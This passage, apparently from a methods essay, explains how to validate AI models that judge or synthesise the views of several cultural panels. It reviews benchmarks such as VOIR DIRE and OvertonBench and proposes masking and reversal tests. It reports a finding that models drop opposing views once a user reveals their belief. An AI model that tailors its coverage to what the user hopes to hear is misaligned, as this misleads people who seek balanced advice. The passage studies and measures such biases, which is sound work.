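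If an American and a Chinese model give the same verdict on the five panels, they may both have followed the panels, or they may share a default. The tester should first record each model's default, then choose two models whose defaults differ on the reply being judged. If no available models differ enough, it would be better to use people with opposed views of the daughter's duty.

### Masking the labels

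Removing "Panel 4" and the country's name from a statement doesn't hide its origin, because dishes, festivals, surnames and turns of phrase can reveal it.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such cues reveal. Twelve models wrote stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. The researchers extracted 4,562 cultural markers from these texts, such as place names, foods and rituals, and trained a program to tell which language each marker came from.

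| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.991 |
| Translated into English | 0.721 |
| Translated, with names replaced | 0.558 |
| Guessing | 0.333 |

The first figure mostly reflects wording and names rather than the models' understanding of three cultures. But about a third of the program's advantage over guessing remained after both changes. The markers were short phrases, and a whole paragraph might reveal more.

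Feng and colleagues also show that deleting a list of words does not reliably hide a character's gender. They removed names and gendered words from the stories and had a program predict whether the main character was female or male. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 for English stories. For French stories it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, since French adjectives and other words still agree with the character's gender.

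To mask the five panels, the tester could have the same translator put every statement into one language, then replace the names of people, places, institutions and foods with neutral words. Someone who won't write the verdict should then try to guess each statement's culture. Random guessing among five cultures succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the guesser does much better, the masking is incomplete, and an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the labels had no influence.

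Masking should remove names and labels but keep the opinions and the reasons for them. P4's statement that a daughter owes her mother her presence may reveal P4's culture, but deleting it would also delete P4's reason for rejecting leaving. If the verdict on reply B rises from 2.6 to 3.0 when only the names and labels are removed, the synthesiser had been scoring B lower because of who supported it.

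### VOIR DIRE and the missing low scores

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of model judges against two cultural panels. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 items, each an image with a question to answer from 1 to 5. Half of the images show American subjects and half show mainland Chinese ones, in matched pairs covering food, fashion and architecture. A typical scene includes convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality but which can mean fresh and reliable meals in mainland China.

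Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators, all between 24 and 30, rated every item. Annotators within each panel agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two panels' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both panels recognised which culture the images came from, so their disagreement was about how good the things shown were.

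Generating the pictures with Gemini 3 Pro Image kept the lighting and composition similar within each pair. A smaller check with 60 real photographs showed the same pattern of bias, but weaker.

Six models rated the items under ten sets of instructions. Three were from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3 VL Flash). Depending on the model, only 6 to 16 per cent of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 items that the American panel rated 2 or lower, the models did so only 10 to 24 per cent of the time. This tendency to avoid low scores resembles a response style in people.

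Lee and colleagues measured each model's lean in two ways. The first, Δ, is the model's average error against the American panel minus its average error against the Chinese panel, so a positive Δ means the model is closer to the Chinese panel.

| Images | Error against American panel | Error against Chinese panel | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | −0.23 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | +0.89 |
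| All | 1.367 | 1.029 | +0.339 |

The other measure, *T*, rates the model's judgements on a scale from −1 (the Chinese panel's view) to +1 (the American panel's view). It averaged −0.35 on Chinese images.

Two common remedies helped little. Telling the models to answer as Americans moved *T* on Chinese images to −0.20, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint. On the 213 items with low American ratings, the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores to between 22 and 27 per cent. Lee and colleagues also showed the models five example images, one for each human rating from 1 to 5, which made the lean slightly stronger (*T* between −0.40 and −0.44). The models gave more 5s but no more 1s and 2s, and changing which panel had rated the examples made little difference. The developer's country changed Δ by only about 0.1, and all six models leaned towards the Chinese panel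 on Chinese images.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that models generally prefer Chinese judgements, although this result looks like evidence against a Western default. They had chosen the contested items to divide the panels, and the Chinese panel gave the higher rating on most of them. The American panel rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones on average, while the Chinese panel rated Chinese images only 0.85 points higher than American ones. A judge that avoids low scores can't match the American panel's low ratings, so its scores end up nearer the Chinese panel's. If the Chinese panel had given the lower ratings, the same tendency would look like a preference for American judgements.

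Lee and colleagues claim that scale use isn't the whole explanation, because some lean remains after personas partly correct the missing low scores. The support for this is weaker than it sounds. Even with the best American persona, the models gave no low score on about three quarters of the items where the American panel gave one, so the low scores still missing could account for much of the remaining lean. A set of items with each panel harsher on half of them would be a better test.

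A judge that always answers 3 without looking at the image is an extreme case of how these measures can mislead. For a single item, *T* is (2*J* − *U* − *C*)/(*U* − *C*), where *J* is the judge's rating and *U* and *C* are the American and Chinese panels' ratings.

| American panel | Chinese panel | Judge | Δ | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | +0.33 |

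The judge seems perfectly balanced in the first row, Chinese in the second and American in the third. If a set of items contained the cases in the last two rows equally often, both measures would average zero. Reporting the judge's error against each panel separately would at least show that it agrees with neither panel.

The five-step test would detect this judge, because its verdict would stay at 3 whichever panel the tester reversed. Items that everybody dislikes would also detect it, but VOIR DIRE has only 39 that both panels rate 2 or lower, compared with 227 that both rate 4 or higher. In the daughter's case, the tester could use reply D, which tells her to leave without arranging any care and which all five panels rate 1. If the synthesiser gives reply D a 3 both with and without the perspectives, the weight on its default is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1.

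## Validating a synthesis when no answer is agreed to be right

A synthesiser that gives its default no weight can still misreport a panel or write advice that nobody can use. Researchers usually validate a rating by recruiting people, averaging their answers and treating the average as correct. This works when nearly everyone agrees, because another group of raters would produce almost the same average. When panels disagree, the average depends on who took part.

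Suppose a synthesiser rates reply A, which tells the daughter to leave, at 4.5, and two teams check this against human ratings. (All figures about the panels and their members are illustrative.) The first team recruits 40 people from each of P1, P2 and P3 and 10 from each of P4 and P5. If everyone gives their own panel's rating, the pooled average is 4.5, which matches the synthesiser's rating exactly. The second team recruits 10 people from each of the first three panels and 40 from each of the other two, and its average is 2.45, about two points below the synthesiser's rating. Each team has weighted the cultures by how many people it happened to recruit from them, so its test mostly measures whether the synthesiser used the same weights.

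Recruiting equal numbers from every panel fixes the weights, but errors can still cancel out. A synthesiser that swapped P1's and P4's ratings of reply A would still report the correct average. Similarly, the model in Wu and Bodhwani's example matched the overall rate while reversing both groups.

### Checking each panel separately

A single verdict can't match both panel P1's rating of 5 and panel P4's rating of 1. To test whether the synthesiser understood the panels, the tester can ask it to predict how each panel will rate, say, 40 new replies, then compare the predictions with the panels' actual ratings.

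The more the panel's members agree with one another, the more closely the predictions can match their ratings. To measure this agreement, the tester sets one member aside and correlates that person's ratings with the average of the other members' ratings. The tester then correlates the synthesiser's predictions with the same average, and repeats both steps for every member.

| Correlation with the rest of the panel | P1 | P4 |
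|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| The synthesiser | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Synthesiser as a share of the member's figure | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The synthesiser correlates more strongly with P1, but it predicts P4 nearly as well as P4's members do. If a panel's members hardly agree, there is no shared view to predict, and the tester should look for subgroups.

The report should include the worst panel's result, because an average could hide a failure for P4 behind good results for P1 and P2. However, the lowest of several uncertain figures tends to be too low. If the synthesiser served all five panels equally well and each share had a standard error of 0.1, the lowest share would on average fall about 0.12 below the true value. Retesting the worst panel with new members shows whether the problem is real.

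The members should also read the finished text and say whether it states their view and reasons correctly, and whether they could accept its recommendation given what the other panels think.

| | Accepts the recommendation | Rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises own view** | The synthesis works for this person | The person lost, but the text is fair to them |
| **Doesn't recognise own view** | The agreement may not last | The text has left this person out |

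Someone in P4 might accept delay even though the text wrongly gives P4's reason as worry about the care home. That agreement is fragile, because a good inspection report would seem to answer P4's objection when it doesn't. To check that people read carefully, the tester can show P4's members two sentences, one giving P4's reason and the other P5's, and ask which is theirs. If they choose at random, either the sentences are unclear or P4's members don't share a reason.

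### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people whether they recognised their views in models' answers. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, tests for Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include every reasonable view. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. There were 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Each participant took three of them, and for each question did the following:

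1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method based on the one behind Polis. An answer covers a group's view if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4. For one question,

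coverage = number of groups whose view the answer covers / number of groups

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. A weighted version weights each group by its share of participants. On gun control, for example, there were six groups. An answer that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (about 61 per cent) and one group with a mixed position (about 5 per cent) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66.

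| | Every view counts equally | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers only one view | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest group's view) |
| The best of the eight answers for each view | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The individual models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The eight models' answers combined still left almost a third of the views uncovered. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

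Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups' ratings vary more, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. An average of 4 is also a stricter test than their own definition, which requires only that most people with a view feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4. About 60 people answered each question, so a small group's average can depend on very few ratings, roughly three for a view held by 5 per cent.

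The rankings changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 political questions but the lowest weighted score on the other 45. The researchers also had earlier ratings of political slant for seven of the models on the political questions. The models that people had rated more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a generic centrist answer can look neutral even if nobody finds their own view in it.

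They then tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could stand in for the participants on the political questions. It used a participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to predict the missing rating. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 from averaging the same person's other ratings, so the model added little.

They nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's. That figure is misleading because they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's predictions and kept those for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by the paper's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks seventh on the human scores and first on the predicted ones. The models' scores are so close together that neither ranking is very reliable, but these results are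 still a poor basis for letting the judge choose between models.

OvertonBench maps disagreement among Americans, so it can't show whether an answer represents people elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none evaluated countries or subgroups separately. A tester would have to repeat the exercise in each of the five cultures to validate the advice to the daughter.

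### Views that nobody holds

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, so a tester also needs to check that somebody holds those views. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) propose PluralEval, which can measure coverage and make this check. They collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their software split the comments into single opinions, clustered those with the same meaning and summarised each cluster. They then used a language model to identify which clusters an answer expressed.

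The scores come from research on search engines:

precision = opinions in the answer that match a cluster / all opinions in the answer

recall = clusters that the answer expresses / all clusters

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is another name for coverage. Suppose an answer to the daughter lists 20 opinions, of which five match the five panels' views and 15 match nothing anyone said. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4.

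Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. If the daughter mentions that she wants to go, the answer might omit P4's objection. A tester should therefore run the synthesis with and without a statement of what the asker hopes to hear. GPT-4.1 also identified the more popular of two opinions less often when the question included the user's belief (71.2 per cent of the time) than when it was neutral (77.4 per cent).

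PluralEval depends on correct matches between answers and clusters. In replies to the paper's reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that the matching model agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 pairs, where guessing would give about 50. Most of its errors were lenient matches between opinions on the same topic that differed slightly in meaning. It could, for example, count P4's duty and P5's doubt about the care as the same reason for staying. The researchers argue that comparisons between models remain valid because the leniency applies to all of them. But it probably helps a model that writes vaguely more than one that writes precisely.

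PluralEval doesn't test whether people perceive answers with higher scores as more pluralistic. It notes that such a test is difficult because raters would need to know all the views in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking people only about their own view. PluralEval is much cheaper, but its reference list represents the people who comment on Reddit.

No sample contains every view that people hold. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much this matters by comparing two equal-sized sets of human texts from creative tasks, such as writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The second set came close to about 89 per cent of the texts in the first, while five open models averaged between 35 and 47 per cent, depending on the task. But 7 to 10 per cent of the human texts in the second set lay outside the range of the first. A view that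 none of P4's 16 members mentioned may likewise be genuine, so the tester should ask the members about it before deleting it.

When Yang and colleagues made the models' output more random, coverage on a task about unusual uses for objects rose from 0.21 to 0.50, but the share of outputs within the human range fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

Who supplied the list of views matters even more if developers train on coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives and for not repeating themselves. On their main test, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion by 37.4 per cent in relative terms. But another model had written the original perspectives, and people only reviewed them later. The trained model clearly learned to produce lists of that kind, but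 this does not show whether people would recognise their own views in its answers.

Even perfect recall and precision can't validate a recommendation. A text that accurately describes the views of all five panels will get the same score whether it recommends leaving, staying or delaying. A one-line recommendation may score close to zero even if the synthesiser followed a rule that every panel had agreed to. Coverage is a good test of how a text reports disagreement, but the recommendation needs separate checks.

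### When model judges agree with one another

Agreement among model judges can be more misleading than disagreement, because evaluators who use several judges often treat agreement as a sign that the scores are right. The judges of the cultural debates described earlier disagreed widely, which at least gave readers a reason not to trust any one of them.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with people on answers in Indian languages. In one part of the study, three people and five models rated the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. The table gives the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person.

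| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Last figure as a share of two people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Whether the answer invents things | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Whether the answer does the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two criteria as subjective and the third as verifiable. On the subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. On the verifiable criterion, most of this gap disappeared. All three rows come from the same set of cultural questions, so the difference comes from what the judges had to rate. A judge that is good at checking whether an answer about daily life meets its requirements may still be poor at judging whether the answer sounds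 right to local people.

A second set of answers gave medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and was judged on four subjective criteria. The correlation between judges averaged 0.18, but their correlation with people was only 0.09. When the judges chose the better of two answers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people.

Models can agree because they all recognise quality, or because similar training has given them the same blind spots. In the second case, adding more judges helps little, as with several personas played by one model. Suppose the correlation between a judge and a person is *r*, and the correlation between two judges is *s*. If these stay the same as the panel of judges grows, the average of *n* judges' scores correlates with one person's scores at

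*r* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*))

With the figures for acceptable language, this gives 0.30 for five judges and never exceeds 0.35, however many judges are added. One other person reaches 0.357, so on this criterion an unlimited number of such models would predict somebody's ratings about as well as one extra human rater does.

Judges and human raters should be compared against the same target, because the average of several people's ratings is easier to predict than one person's. On the verifiable criterion, a judge's correlation is 0.418 with one person's ratings and 0.519 with the average of three people's. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.474, so the judges appear better than the human raters only when the judges alone are compared with the average.

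Fine-tuning three open models on human ratings made their range of scores as wide as the human range, but raised their average correlation with human scores only from 0.08 to 0.13. A judge can therefore learn to use low scores without learning which answers deserve them. None of these criteria involved a conflict of values, so judges might do better or worse on the daughter's question.

### What a model judge needs in each culture

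According to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models wrote balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when asked to act as judges. For example, they recommended vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds, and tended to answer "no" where the scientific evidence was mixed. A model that writes a balanced essay on the daughter's dilemma therefore may not score the replies impartially.

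*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) checked an AI judge against human annotators. GPT-5 scored models' explanations of cultural norms, and three trained annotators independently scored 400 of the same explanations. The judge's scores correlated strongly with the annotators' scores (0.72 to 0.81), but they disagreed seriously in 78 cases. About 38 per cent of these cases involved fine distinctions between subgroups, 32 per cent involved conflicts between norms, and 24 per cent involved confusing length with logical consistency.

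The benchmarks in that study cover more than a hundred countries, so its three annotators can't have come from all of them. The annotators also had written norms and explanations to compare the answers with. Their agreement with GPT-5 is good evidence that the model can apply a scoring guide, but weaker evidence that it judges as members of each culture would.

To use a model judge for the five panels, the tester would need to do the following in every culture:

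1. Recruit at least three members of the culture to rate each reply in their own language, without seeing the judge's scores.
2. Include replies that this culture rates low, since VOIR DIRE's judges rarely gave low scores even when a panel did.
3. Compare the judge with single members, and those members with one another, separately for each criterion.
4. Ask the members to explain the largest disagreements, because a wrong fact and an unfamiliar norm need different remedies.
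5. Repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions change.

A hundred replies per culture are probably too few. If the true correlations are 0.36 between two people and 0.21 between a judge and a person, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 replies and about 0.065 with 400. These are rough figures for one pair of each kind, and more raters would help. Passing in P1 doesn't count for P4, so if the judge reaches 90 per cent of P1's internal agreement but only 60 per cent of P4's, people should rate the replies for P4, even though this makes the test slower and more expensive.

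### Would the panels accept the opposite?

A text can pass the acceptance check because it makes no definite claim. "The daughter should balance her duties with her hopes" would offend hardly anyone in the five panels. To detect this, the tester reverses every panel's ratings and reasons, as in the test of the default, and has the synthesiser write a second text from the reversed set. Panel members then read both texts in random order, without knowing which came from their own ratings, and answer the recognition and acceptance questions for each.

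Suppose each panel has 16 members, and the tester counts those who answer yes to both questions.

| Text | Based on the real ratings | Based on the reversed ratings | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Balance duties with hopes" | 72 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 0.03 |
| The text that reports each panel's view | 55 of 80 | 9 of 80 | 0.58 |

The first text is more popular, but people like its reversed version almost as much, so the daughter can learn almost nothing from it about what the panels think. The second text loses some readers because it takes a definite position. Comparing each text with its reversed version also corrects for people who agree with anything out of politeness, since they will accept both.

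The tester should compare the whole texts, because the recommendation can stay the same without being vague. After the reversal, the lowest ratings are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the lowest-rating rule still recommends delay. But the second text would have to report that P4 most wants the daughter to leave and considers delay bad advice, and P4's members would reject it.

A synthesis can fail this test without being faulty. If all five panels gave every reply a 3, reversing the ratings would change nothing. The synthesiser should then report that the panels see no difference between the replies.

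### Trying other rules

Each of the three replies wins under some rule, so a synthesiser that reports only its winner would make the matter look more settled to the daughter than it is.

Before collecting ratings, the synthesiser should list the rules that somebody involved would seriously defend, and later report which reply each one selects. Counting how many rules select each reply isn't useful. The average, the Borda count and majority voting all select A, but they reflect the same majority, so their agreement doesn't make A better advice.

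The scores can be stable even if the ranking is not. The rules considered here are the average, weighted equally, by population or by stake; the fifth root of the product of the ratings; and the lowest rating.

| Reply | Lowest score under any rule | Highest score under any rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave | 1 | 3.6 |
| B: stay | 1 | 4.5 |
| C: delay | 3 | 3.8 |

Delay is acceptable advice under every rule, although other options score higher under several of them. Calling delay acceptable is therefore much safer than calling it best. The score for staying depends almost entirely on the rule, so a benchmark should not treat staying as the correct answer.

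The winner can also be uncertain under a single rule. With 16 members per panel and ratings that have a standard deviation of 1 within each panel, A's lead of 0.2 over C on the equal average has a standard error of about 0.16, if people's ratings of the two replies are independent. A new sample from the same cultures could easily put C ahead.

### What to report

A single, unqualified verdict is appropriate when every rule on the list gives the same answer and no panel strongly objects. Rejecting reply D, which tells the daughter to leave without arranging any care, meets this standard because all five panels rate it 1.

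When somebody has to act and the rules or panels disagree, the synthesiser should give a verdict with dissent, naming the rule it used, the panels that wanted a different verdict and their reasons. This suits the daughter if she has asked for a recommendation, and a moderator who has to keep or remove a post.

A range is better when the score will be used in later calculations. A developer could give reply C a score of 3 to 3.8 and check whether a model's benchmark rank changes within that range. Reply B's range of 1 to 4.5 is so wide that the developer should leave the item out or score it separately for each culture.

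The synthesiser should give no verdict if a panel doesn't recognise its own view in the text, if the panels would accept the reversed version just as readily, or if the default has a large weight. It should also withhold a verdict if the decision can wait and a simple inquiry could settle a fact on which the panels disagree. A moderator who must decide anyway should record which check failed.

The daughter's report could look like this. It uses invented results for 16 recruited people per panel.

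| Panel | Rating of C | Favourite reply | Members who recognise their view | Members who accept the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | A (5) | 15 | 10 |
| P2 | 3 | A (5) | 14 | 11 |
| P3 | 3 | A (5) | 13 | 10 |
| P4 | 4 | B (5) | 15 | 13 |
| P5 | 4 | B (5) | 14 | 13 |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | C: delay and decide with the family |
| Weights | No numerical weights; each panel's rating can set the lowest score |
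| Scale correction | None; every panel rated the bad anchor 1 and the excellent anchor 5 |
| Rule | Choose the reply with the highest lowest rating; agreed before anyone rated the replies |
| Default weight | About 0.05; the default for C was 5, the rule gives 3, and the synthesiser's rating averaged 3.1 over ten runs |
| Other rules | Equal average: A; population weights: B; stake-based weights: C |
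| Reversal test | 55 of 80 members accept and recognise the real text; 9 of 80 accept and recognise the reversed one |
| Dissent | Every panel preferred another reply. P1, P2 and P3 wanted the daughter to leave. P4 wanted her to stay out of duty, and P5 because it doubts the care |
| Open fact | The quality of the care. If it is good, four panels would approve of A, but P4's rating of 1 would keep C first under this rule |
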